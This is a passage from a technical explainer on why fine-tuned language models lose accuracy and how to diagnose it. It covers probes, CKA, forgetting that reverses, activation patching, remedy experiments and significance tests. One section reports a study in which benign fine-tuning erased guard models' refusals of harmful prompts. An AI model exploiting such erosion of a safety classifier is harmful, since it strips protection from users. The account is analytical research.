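Longer training did more damage. After ten tasks in sequence, accuracy on the first one had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8%, and a refitted probe reached 64.8%. A network four times as wide had almost the same final accuracy, 21.2%, but the probe reached 70.5%, a difference that final accuracy alone would not have revealed.

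### Why similarity scores can't prove damage

Refitting a probe requires labelled examples. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced as a similarity index in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, does not. The experimenter runs both models on the same $n$ prompts and puts the activations into two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per prompt. After subtracting the mean from each column, the linear version is

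$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. (Davari and colleagues print the two norms in the denominator squared, as do Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. This must be a slip, because a set of activations compared with itself would then not score 1.)

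*RL's Razor* (2025) uses another form of the formula that is easier to understand. The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the similarity between each pair of prompts in one model, and $YY^\top$ contains the same similarities for the other model. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between these matrices and ranges from 0 to 1. A high score means that prompts with similar activations in one model also tend to have similar activations in the other.

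Rotating all the activations or multiplying them by one constant leaves CKA unchanged, but *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes that other invertible linear changes affect it. These changes destroy no information, and a refitted linear probe can undo them, so a change in CKA alone doesn't show that the representations are damaged.

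An invented example shows how far wrong the score can go. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated features, approval and topic, with variances $a_1$ and $a_2$ before fine-tuning and $b_1$ and $b_2$ after it. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{a_1b_1+a_2b_2}{\sqrt{a_1^2+a_2^2}\,\sqrt{b_1^2+b_2^2}}$$

If fine-tuning changes the variances of the two features from 100 and 1 to 1 and 100, CKA between the original and fine-tuned representations is 0.02, although a probe can still read both features perfectly. If the variances start at 1 and 100 and fine-tuning erases approval completely, leaving 0 and 100, CKA is 0.99995.

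The same problem occurs in real networks, but it is milder. Davari and colleagues compared their probe results with CKA values that Ramasesh and colleagues measured in the same experimental setting.

| Network and block | CKA | Probe before | Probe after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, first | 0.97 | 63.5% | 64.6% |
| ResNet, second to last | 0.31 | 80.1% | 79.0% |
| ResNet, last | 0.22 | 85.8% | 80.1% |
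| VGG, first | 0.95 | 67.9% | 66.9% |
| VGG, last | 0.66 | 81.5% | 75.5% |

The same loss of about one point occurred with a CKA of 0.31 in one network and 0.95 in the other. But the lower scores tend to come from the later blocks, where more information was lost, so CKA is a reasonable way to choose which layers to probe.

The size of the change in the weights is also poor evidence of damage. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing connections, can change many weights a lot without changing any output. A small change can also do great harm if it affects a direction that the task depends on.

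### Feature distortion

The later layers can also produce wrong outputs from activations that have hardly changed, if those layers have adapted to other activations. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this for networks that get a new output layer before fine-tuning.

Their theory uses a model with two linear layers, $f(x) = v^\top Bx$, where $B$ computes the features and $v$ combines them into an answer. Gradient descent changes $B$ only along directions that occur in the training inputs. Features in other directions stay the same, but $v$ adapts to the changed features.

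In a small invented example, the correct answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The model starts with the single feature $x_1 + x_2$ and multiplies it by a weight $v$, so it only needs to learn $v = 2$. In all the training examples, $x_2$ is zero. If training adjusts only $v$, starting from 0, $v$ reaches 2 and the model is correct for all inputs. If training adjusts both layers, the feature becomes $1.60x_1 + x_2$ and $v$ becomes 1.25. The model then computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is correct on the training data but wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero.

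Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in ten tests with image models. On data like the training set, full fine-tuning was more accurate than training only the output layer (85% against 83%), but on shifted data it was less accurate (59% against 66%). Training the output layer first and then the whole network was more accurate than full fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on data like the training set and by 10 points on shifted data.

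The effect depended on good original features and a large shift. It probably matters less for language models, which usually keep their trained output layer, so fine-tuning doesn't begin with the large errors that a random one causes. Still, the features of the unfamiliar images changed less than those of the familiar ones, so probing only the unfamiliar images could miss the problem.

### Forgetting that undoes itself

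In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (October 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues give the most detailed account of how facts can be hidden inside a language model. They taught a small transformer the biographies of invented people, as Zheng and colleagues did in their spurious-forgetting experiment, but without the recovery training.

The model first learned facts about two groups of 2,000 people, A and B. The researchers split the possible answers to each question, such as city names, into two halves, and took all of group A's answers from the first half and all of group B's from the second. Fine-tuning then taught the model facts about 500 new people.

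When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model slowly forgot facts about both old groups. When they came only from B's half, it kept most of the facts about B, but its memory of A went through three phases:

1. **Collapse:** accuracy on A fell from nearly 100% to 12%, well before the model had learned the new facts.
2. **Recovery:** accuracy partly returned as the model learned the new facts, although the training data never mentioned group A.
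3. **Erosion:** accuracy then declined slowly and did not come back.

At the lowest point of the collapse, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half for 86% of the facts. The model had kept most of the facts about A but gave answers from the wrong half.

To explain this, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler model. Each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which stands for the answer. The key of fact $i$ is

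$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a direction that all keys share and $e_i$ is a random direction that belongs to one fact. In a question about somebody's hometown, $\mu$ corresponds roughly to the wording and $e_i$ to the name. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how similar the keys are. The model computes a hidden state $h_i = W_1k_i$, normalises its length, and turns the result into probabilities:

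$$p_i = \text{softmax}\big(W_2\,\text{RMS}(h_i)\big), \qquad \text{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in $h$.

**Why the old facts move together.** Let $\delta_b$ be the error of a new fact $b$, meaning the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of $\delta_b k_b^\top$ from $W_1$. This changes the hidden state of an old fact $a$ by the same multiple of

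$$-(k_b^\top k_a)\,\delta_b$$

Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so $k_b^\top k_a$ is close to $\alpha$ for every pair of facts. Averaging over all the new facts gives

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction, at a speed proportional to $\alpha$.

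This common shift does harm because every new answer lies in the same half. At first, the model spreads its guesses for the new facts over both halves, so all the errors push towards the half with the new answers, and the old facts get the same push. Accuracy on A fell to 17% in the simple model, but the correct answer still ranked first within A's half for 93% of the facts. When the new answers came from both halves, the old hidden states still moved nearly as far together, but the push towards either half was only a tenth as strong.

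**Why the shift reverses.** Normalisation fixes the length of the hidden state, so a larger common part leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. Early in fine-tuning, the individual parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, and shrinking them lowers the loss. The shift therefore grows. Once the model has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers, shrinking them raises the loss, and training reduces the shift again. With $s$ for the size of the shift and $\sigma$ for the size of the individual part, Palit and colleagues derive

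$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{individual}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

The two $\gamma$ terms measure how strongly the shared direction and the individual parts favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The shared term soon drops to about zero, because the shared direction can select the right half but not the right answer within it. After that, the shift grows while $\gamma_{\text{individual}}$ is negative and shrinks once it is positive. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to $ds/dt = \alpha\gamma_{\text{shared}}$, which has no term to reverse the shift. In simulations without normalisation, the old facts never came back.

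Some old facts are lost permanently because the keys of two facts also overlap slightly by chance. Each old fact therefore drifts in its own way towards the answers of the new facts whose keys resemble its own, and nothing in the equations reverses this drift. When the simple model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as that of a random new fact.

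The simple model therefore shows two kinds of forgetting that happen at different speeds. Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small language models, where outputs changed long before representations decayed. Blocking the shared direction throughout fine-tuning prevented the collapse but not the erosion, and after 5,000 steps the old facts were no better preserved with the block (45%) than without it (51%).

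### Removing the shift

Palit and colleagues then tested the explanation in the transformer. For each type of question, they averaged the change in the logits over all the facts about A and subtracted this average. This removed the collapse but not the slow erosion. In a second transformer, which also had feed-forward layers, as most language models do, the subtraction raised accuracy at the worst point from 53% to 99%.

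The end of the collapse also depended on how much the model had learned, as the theory predicts. With different learning rates and batch sizes, the first transformer reached its lowest accuracy anywhere between step 34 and step 100, but it had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With fewer new facts to learn, the turning point came after the model had learned a larger share of them, so the 36% to 44% range is not a fixed threshold.

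Subtracting an average works only if all the old facts come up in similar prompts. For an ordinary language model, the researchers edited the weights instead. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes the change in a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2u_2v_2^\top + \dots$$

Each piece maps the part of the input along $v_i$ to the output direction $u_i$, scaled by $\sigma_i$ (here a singular value, unrelated to the earlier $\sigma$). The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. A change shared by all the new facts should dominate the first piece, so removing that piece should bring back the old facts.

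The test used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, which recalled 87% of 422 real-world facts. The researchers fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages or on the manufacturers of real products. They then removed the first piece of the change that fine-tuning had made to each of 112 weight matrices. As a control, they removed a random piece of the same size instead.

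| New facts | Training step | Old facts, no edit | First piece removed | Random piece removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, first piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

At step 80 with the invented people, the model had lost 59 points and the edit restored 49 of them. The facts behind those 49 points cannot have been erased, because the edit contains no information about them. The remaining 10 points may be real loss, but a better edit might have recovered some of them.

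With the real products, training never brought the old facts back. At step 400 the edit still restored 24 of the 32 lost points, although the steady decline in scores looks like permanent loss. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift stays because it remains useful. A product's name hints at its maker, as a car model suggests a car company, whereas an invented name gives no hint about the person's employer. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model.

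The edit also lowered accuracy on the new facts, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, the researchers compared edited and unedited models that knew equally many new facts. When both knew 34% of the new product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73%. The unedited model never did as well on both old and new facts at any point in the original training run.

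The random control is weaker than it appears because a random direction barely overlaps with the activations that occur, so removing it can hardly affect anything. The control does show that size alone doesn't explain the result, but removing the second or third piece would be a stricter comparison.

This test suits LoRA adapters well because an adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 such pieces. An experimenter can remove or gradually shrink them one at a time and score the old task after every change. In OLMo, the first piece made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical weight change, which is another reason not to judge damage by how far the weights have moved.

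### Moving activations between models

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model can use it. To test whether it can, an experimenter can copy activations between the original and fine-tuned models while both process the same prompt, a technique called activation patching. Copying the activations of every token at one layer is equivalent to running the early layers of one model followed by the late layers of the other.

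Suppose the original model rates a review correctly and the fine-tuned one does not. If patching the original's layer 15 activations into the fine-tuned model makes it answer correctly, its later layers still work and the fault lies earlier. If patching the fine-tuned model's activations into the original still gives a correct answer, the information is intact in its old form and the fault lies later. If both patches fail, the fine-tuned model's earlier and later layers may have changed together, so that neither set works with the original's layers any more. This mismatch could make both patches fail even if the representations are undamaged.

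Patching between models works only if their activations remain compatible after fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) found that activations stayed compatible in one case where fine-tuning improved a model. The paper compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Each model had to read a list such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q" and say what a given box contained.

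They first located the circuit in Llama-7B that does this job, a set of 72 attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another). They then switched off all the other heads in each model by replacing their outputs with averages.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | 72 heads from Llama-7B | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0% |
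| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 1% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 1% |

The same heads accounted for most of the task performance in every model, and they performed their role better after training on arithmetic. When Prakash and colleagues copied the circuit's activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, Llama-7B also got better at the task. Its later layers could evidently use activations from a model that had since been trained on something else.

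If the same procedure fails on a model that has lost an ability, the researcher can compare that failure with this result, which shows that the procedure can succeed after ordinary fine-tuning, with or without LoRA. The result does not show that fine-tuning leaves representations intact in general, because nothing had gone wrong in the models tested here.

Weights can be swapped in the same way. Palit and colleagues restored one group of weights at a time to its values before fine-tuning and measured how much of the common shift disappeared. In the first transformer, the weights that determine what attention heads output accounted for 84% of the shift, and those that determine which words the heads attend to accounted for 11%. The collapse was therefore mostly a change in what the heads output about each fact, rather than in which words they attended to.

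### Right inside, wrong outside

Even an undamaged model can contain the correct answer and give a wrong one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 public models without fine-tuning them. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, then added 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs changed every time, so the model had to get the answer from the prompt.

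The researchers fitted a probe on a third of the prompts, chose the layer on another third and tested on the rest. Two models made too few mistakes to analyse. In the other 14, the probe found the correct word in about 32% of the cases where the model was wrong, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight words. The figure for the best model was 65%.

A probe might do this by picking up whichever word came last, so the researchers kept the list fixed and changed only the noun in the question. The probe then identified the right word for the new noun about half the time on average, with a range of 11% to 98% across models. A probe that ignored the question would have been right 12.5% of the time, so in most of the models the activations contained information about the answer to that specific question.

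They also tested whether the information could affect the output. They shifted the activations away from the typical pattern for the model's answer and towards the one for the probe's answer whenever the two answers differed. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 16.8 points. A random shift of the same size corrected between 2% and 18% of the errors. The probe-guided shift also made between 3% and 36% of the previously correct answers wrong.

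If a probe can read the right answer in a third of a fine-tuned model's errors, the proportion may be the same for the original model. Researchers therefore need to run the same probe on the original model's errors before concluding that fine-tuning cut the output off from the knowledge. The probe also failed on about two thirds of the errors, where the information was either missing or not in a form that a linear probe could read.

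### When harmful and harmless prompts look the same

In the studies so far, much of what seemed lost was still there. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) report a case that looks more like real destruction. They fine-tuned three guard models, which screen the prompts that reach another AI system, on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of harmless instructions. They then compared the models' activations for harmful and harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning.

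The table gives results for the last layer examined. The separation score is the distance between the average activations of the two kinds of prompt, divided by the spread within each kind.

| Guard model | Harmful prompts refused | Separation score | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% → 0% | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% → 15% | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | 35% → 5% | 0.97 → 1.01 | 0.83 |

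After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian stopped refusing, and its activations no longer distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. WildGuard also refused far less often, but its activations separated the two kinds of prompt as well as before. Hossain and colleagues attribute WildGuard's failure to the step that turns activations into a decision, in which case the information was present but unused. CKA was the same for WildGuard and LlamaGuard-3, although LlamaGuard-3 refused slightly more often than before. This doesn't fit well with their conclusion that measures such as CKA reliably predict safety behaviour.

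The Granite Guardian result needs checking before anyone treats it as proof of erasure. Scores of exactly zero for both separation and CKA suggest that the model produced nearly the same activations for every prompt, which could reflect severe damage or a numerical error in the measurement. The paper also gives two different values for the distance between the two averages in the original model, 12.19 in a table and 20.39 in a figure. Refitting a probe at several earlier layers would show whether the distinction had disappeared throughout the model or only near the end.

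The measure of behaviour is also weak. It uses 20 harmful prompts, so a single answer changes the result by 5 percentage points, and it identifies refusals by keyword. Even before fine-tuning, 90% of LlamaGuard-3's outputs counted as neither refusing nor complying. Guard models are built to classify prompts, so many of these outputs may have been proper classifications that the keyword search didn't recognise.

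Still, Hossain and colleagues did measure activations. In *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) claim to have found "irreversible representation drift" without measuring activations. They studied DiLoCo, a method that lets several computers train a model separately for many steps before combining their results. Their model was nanochat, a small open-source chatbot, and any damage would have come from its initial training rather than from fine-tuning.

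After all the later training stages, a model trained with the standard method throughout scored 33.0% on MMLU. A model trained with DiLoCo throughout scored 24.7%, about the same as guessing among four options. A third model, pretrained with DiLoCo and then switched to standard training for the later stages, scored 24.5%. The researchers concluded that DiLoCo had damaged the representations in a way that later training couldn't repair.

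A simpler explanation is that the DiLoCo model may have learned less. Its loss at the end of pretraining was higher than the standard model's by roughly 0.15 to 0.20, and it scored lower on a general benchmark (0.179 against 0.207). To test this, the researchers could have stopped the standard run early, at the same loss as the DiLoCo model, and put both models through the same later stages. If the standard model had then scored well on MMLU, something other than the loss would have to explain the difference, and it would be worth fitting probes to both models to find out what.

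## How can remedies be paired so that they separate the explanations?

The common practice of trying fixes until one works can lead engineers to misdiagnose a failing model, because a fix may act on several causes at once. A smaller learning rate, for example, helps a model keep both its answer format and its old activations. A fix may also make up for a fault without removing it, as a digit mask does when a model ignores the reviews and answers 5 by default.

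### When a successful remedy is evidence

A remedy is diagnostic only if the rival explanations predict different results for it. Let $R$ be the result "the remedy restored most of the lost accuracy", $C$ instruction-following collapse and $D$ representation damage. Then

$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(D\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid D)}\cdot\frac{P(C)}{P(D)}$$

Suppose a logit mask would restore most of the accuracy in 90% of models with instruction-following collapse and in 10% of models with representation damage. If the mask works, the odds of collapse against damage become nine times as high. A KL anchor is a training penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the original model. If it would work in 80% of cases under either explanation, its success would not change the odds.

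In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) inferred a cause from a remedy with this weakness. They suspected that fine-tuning does harm because the example answers are unlike what the model would write itself. This gap is between the training data and the model, not between training and test data. As a remedy, they had the original model rewrite the example answers in its own words before training.

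Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on examples of calling software functions. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 66% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning, but was 68% after fine-tuning with rewritten answers. In a further experiment, losses were smaller when a larger share of the answers was rewritten. They took this as confirming their explanation.

As the share of rewritten answers grew, the model's outputs stayed closer to the original model's, its weights moved less and its scores rose. Rewriting also preserves the model's usual way of answering, so it should help against instruction-following collapse. The smaller weight changes might also have prevented damage to the activations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the function-calling data changed scores on knowledge benchmarks by less than a point, which fits a collapse at least as well as it fits the paper's explanation.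 The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewriting works, but it gives little reason to prefer one explanation over the others.

### Eight remedies and their predicted results

A mitigation arm is an experimental condition that applies one remedy to the failing model or to its training. The table shows what to expect from eight such arms if the failure has a single cause.

| Remedy | Needs retraining? | Distribution shift | Instruction-following collapse | Representation damage | Specific? |
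|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts, worded like the fine-tuning data | No | Recovery, if the wording had changed | Little change, unless the fine-tuning data taught the form | Little change | Yes, for wording |
| Logit mask | No | Little change | Recovery | Valid digits, accuracy near guessing | Yes, for form |
| Activation repair | No | Little change | Recovery, if the repair removes the new habit | Recovery | Only with the mask on |
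| KL anchor | Yes | Some recovery | Recovery | Some recovery | No |
| Mixed-in instruction data | Yes | Recovery, if the data resemble the test items | Recovery | Some recovery | No |
| Lower LoRA rank | Yes | Some recovery | Some recovery | Some recovery | No |
| Frozen layers | Yes | Some recovery | Some recovery | Recovery, if the damage arose in those layers | No |
| Representation-level penalty | Yes | Some recovery | Some recovery | Recovery | No |

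All five remedies that need retraining keep the new model closer to the old one in some way, so every explanation predicts that they will help at least a little. Some of these remedies can be made more specific. For example, an experimenter could freeze equally large blocks of layers in turn. If freezing only gives general protection, it should work about equally well wherever the block is.

Even a remedy that acts directly on the activations may not be specific to representation damage. *Learning from the Undesirable* (Nam, Kim and Jeong, 2026) adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. At each step, the method copies the model temporarily, updates the copy to be slightly worse at the training task, and penalises differences between the activations of the model and the copy. The penalty makes the activations stable against a harmful update, but doesn't hold them at their values before fine-tuning.

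Nam and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K with and without the penalty. The penalty raised average scores from 51.5% to 54.2% on mathematics and from 44.1% to 45.7% on helpfulness benchmarks. They also report that it reduced the variation in scores between differently worded prompts by 92.1%. These results support the penalty as a training method but do not separate the explanations, because less sensitivity to wording is what a remedy for distribution shift should produce, and the other gains could have come from less damage to the activations.

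Whether a remedy involves retraining also affects what its success shows. Matched prompts and masks don't change the weights, so any ability they reveal was already present in the failing model. Retraining with a KL anchor produces a different model, which may never have had the fault. If the retrained model does well, the failure was preventable, but the failing model may still have lost the knowledge or merely stopped expressing it.

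Remedies that need no retraining are also easy to combine with the others. An experimenter who has trained a model with a KL anchor can test it both with and without a mask by adding just one run over the test items. If the anchored model does much better than the failing model in free decoding but no better under the mask, the anchor mainly preserved the form of the answers.

### Three controls

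Any extra training changes a model, so a gain may have nothing to do with the remedy's content. Pairing the remedy with a sham can test for this. The sham in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) has the same prompts, number of examples, data order, optimizer and amount of training as the real version, but different labels. The default version randomises the labels. A stricter version keeps each label as frequent as in the real data but gives exactly half of the examples a label that differs from the real one.

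*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) tested whether small code-writing models can learn from descriptions of their own errors. It requires a remedy to beat both the untreated model and a sham, which here was an adapter trained with the errors assigned to the wrong tasks. The real adapter, trained with the errors matched to their own tasks, solved 8 programming tasks, the same number as the untreated model. The sham solved 10. If the real adapter had also solved 10, a study without the sham might have credited the error descriptions with the gain.

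A KL anchor needs a different sham control, because its effect may come only from changing the model less. *Neural FOXP2* (2026) compares an intervention on a model's neurons with controls that change the output probabilities by the same amount. For an anchor, the experimenter could lower the learning rate of an ordinary run until its outputs differ from the original model's by as much as the anchored run's do. If the two runs then score similarly, the anchor had no benefit beyond limiting that difference.

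Sham remedies can have real effects. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found a similar contrast between a Qwen and a Llama model in its replication.

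The reason is still disputed. The Qwen model may have seen the test problems, since it could complete 54.6% of them from the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random updates can strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out. Correct rewards raised the score only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. To see this, an experimenter needs both the untreated model and the sham, starting from the same weights as the real arm.

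The original model can serve as a control for every remedy, including training remedies as well as the mask. When the remedy is mixing instruction data into fine-tuning, the control is to train the original model on the instruction data alone. If that raises its score by 5 points, an equal gain in the mixed arm doesn't show that the remedy preserved anything.

**Testing a remedy on a second task that it should not help shows whether its effect is limited to the supposed cause.** Deng also trained adapters for invented users and asked the models about facts that were or were not in the users' histories. Setting part of each adapter to zero in layers 21 to 35 raised correct rejections of absent facts from 40% to 73%. The same change in layers 5 to 19 lowered them by 3 points, so the choice of layers mattered. But the change in layers 21 to 35 also reduced recall of facts that were in the histories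 from 42% to 22%, so the models may just have become more likely to say that something was never mentioned.

The controls can be combined. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tried to improve a model's confidence on science questions, the subject where an earlier test had found it weakest. Training on science questions doubled the gap between its confidence in right and wrong science answers, from 0.076 to 0.152. Training on the same number of geography questions, deliberately the wrong subject, raised the gap to 0.133, so about three quarters of the apparent effect did not require science questions.

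### A worked example with 400 items

Suppose a fine-tuned model rates 400 product reviews from 1 to 5. The experimenter tests both this model and the original with and without a mask, and with and without prompts worded like the fine-tuning data. Testing every combination of these conditions is called a factorial design. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| | No remedy | Mask | Matched prompts | Both |
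|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 40% | 52% | 46% | 64% |
| Original model | 70% | 71% | 70% | 71% |

The mask raises the fine-tuned model's score by 12 points and the original model's by 1, for a net effect of 11 points. Matched prompts raise the fine-tuned model's score by 6 points but don't change the original's, so the matched wording isn't simply easier to understand.

If the two remedies acted independently, both together would add 18 points. They actually add 24. The difference is the interaction:

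$$I = 64 - 52 - 46 + 40 = 6 \text{ points}$$

The sign of the interaction helps separate the explanations. If matched prompts worked only by reminding the model to answer with a digit, they would leave less for the mask to repair, and the interaction would be negative. Here it is positive, since the mask adds 12 points with the old prompts and 18 with the matched ones. The matched prompts probably help the model find the right rating, but it often still gives that rating in the wrong form, so the improvement appears only under the mask.

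An experiment that tested each remedy only on its own would have missed this. Adding the separate effects predicts a score of 58%, which is 13 points below the original's 71%, but the true remainder is 7 points. Separate tests can also overstate the combined effect. If both remedies repaired the same 48 reviews, the four scores would be 40%, 52%, 52% and 52%. Each remedy alone would seem to explain 12 points, but together they would still explain only 12.

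Because of the interaction, each remedy's share depends on which one comes first. A fair compromise is to average over both orders:

| | Applied first | Applied second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 52 − 40 = 12 | 64 − 46 = 18 | 15 |
| Matched prompts | 46 − 40 = 6 | 64 − 52 = 12 | 9 |

The unexplained remainder is the gap between the two models when each has both remedies, 71 − 64 = 7 points. The three figures add up to 31 rather than the original gap of 30 because the mask also raised the original model's score by 1 point. Subtracting that point from the mask's share gives 14 points for form, 9 for wording and 7 unexplained.

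Even after remedies for the other two explanations have been tried, the 7 points may not be representation damage, because matched prompts change only the wording. The reviews may still be about unfamiliar products, or the test set may contain fewer 5-star ratings than the fine-tuning data. Reweighting the answers would test the second possibility, and a refitted probe would provide direct evidence about damage.

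Three remedies give eight combinations per model, and eight remedies give 256, which is more than anyone will train. A sensible compromise is to test each retrained model with all four combinations of the mask and matched prompts.

### Could the difference be due to chance?

The mask raised the number of correct answers by 48, from 160 to 208. Suppose it corrected 60 wrong answers and spoiled 12 correct ones. (It can spoil an answer such as "A solid 4", which a loose parser accepts, if the masked model starts with a 5.)

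Both conditions use the same 400 reviews, so the right test is a paired comparison. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend one based on McNemar's test, which ignores the items where both conditions are right or both are wrong. If the mask had no real effect, each of the other items would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. With $b$ items corrected and $c$ spoiled, McNemar's statistic is

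$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(60-12)^2}{60+12}=32$$

Values above 3.84 occur by chance about 5% of the time, and values of 32 or more occur less than once in a million times. When there are few changes, an exact calculation with the coin-toss probabilities is better.

*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives a 95% interval for the difference that uses the same counts:

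$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{(b+c)-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

For the mask, the gain is 12 points, plus or minus 4. Treating the two runs as if they had used different reviews would widen the margin to plus or minus 7. Pairing helps more when fewer items change. If the mask had corrected 130 answers and spoiled 82, the gain would still be 12 points, but the statistic would be only 10.9.

On a small test set, a few changed answers can look important. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on function calls lowered the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, from 13.4% to 9.8%. They describe this as a decline of 27%, which corresponds to a drop from 22 correct solutions to 16. An exact two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.03 if the model lost six solutions and gained none, and 0.07 if it lost seven and gained one.

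The interaction in the worked example is less certain than the mask's effect because it combines four scores. The experimenter computes, for each review,

$$d_i = y_i^{\text{both}}-y_i^{\text{mask}}-y_i^{\text{prompts}}+y_i^{\text{none}}$$

where each $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of $d_i$ is the interaction. If its standard deviation is 0.6, the standard error is $0.6/\sqrt{400}$, or 3 points, and the 95% interval runs from just above 0 to 12. The explanation of how the two remedies work together therefore needs confirmation on more reviews.

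### Reviews from the same user

These calculations assume that the reviews are independent. If the 400 reviews come from 50 users with eight each, they probably aren't. If a user writes sarcastically, the model may fail on all eight of their reviews. When each user has a separate adapter, as in Deng's experiments, all eight answers also depend on the same trained weights.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a standard error that allows for such clusters. In slightly rearranged form, it is

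$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{u}\Big(\sum_{i\in u}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $u$ runs over users and $d_i$ is now the change in the score on item $i$. The formula adds up the deviations within each user before squaring them. If a user's reviews all change in the same direction, the sum is large. If they change independently, the deviations partly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

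With eight reviews per user and a correlation of 0.2 between changes for the same user, the variance is $1 + 7\times0.2 = 2.4$ times as large. The interval for the mask widens from 8–16 points to about 6–18. The adjustment can be larger. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

### Many arms

An experiment with eight useless remedies, each tested at the 5% level, has a 34% chance of at least one false success if the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each remedy needs a p-value of 0.625% or less. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, applies that limit to the smallest p-value, 5%/7 to the next smallest, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The mask easily passes. A remedy with a p-value of 2% fails if that is the smallest of the eight,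 although it would be significant if it were the only one tested.

Stricter limits make real effects harder to detect, and 400 items don't leave much room. When a remedy changes 18% of the answers, as the mask does here, the smallest effect that the experiment would detect 80% of the time is about

$$(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{0.18}{400}}\approx 5.9 \text{ points}$$

even without any correction. It would often miss a remedy with a true effect of 3 points. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) argues that comparisons between compressed and full-precision models routinely have this problem, and its title suggests the cure, which is to calculate and record the detectable effect before running the test.

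### Showing that a remedy changed nothing

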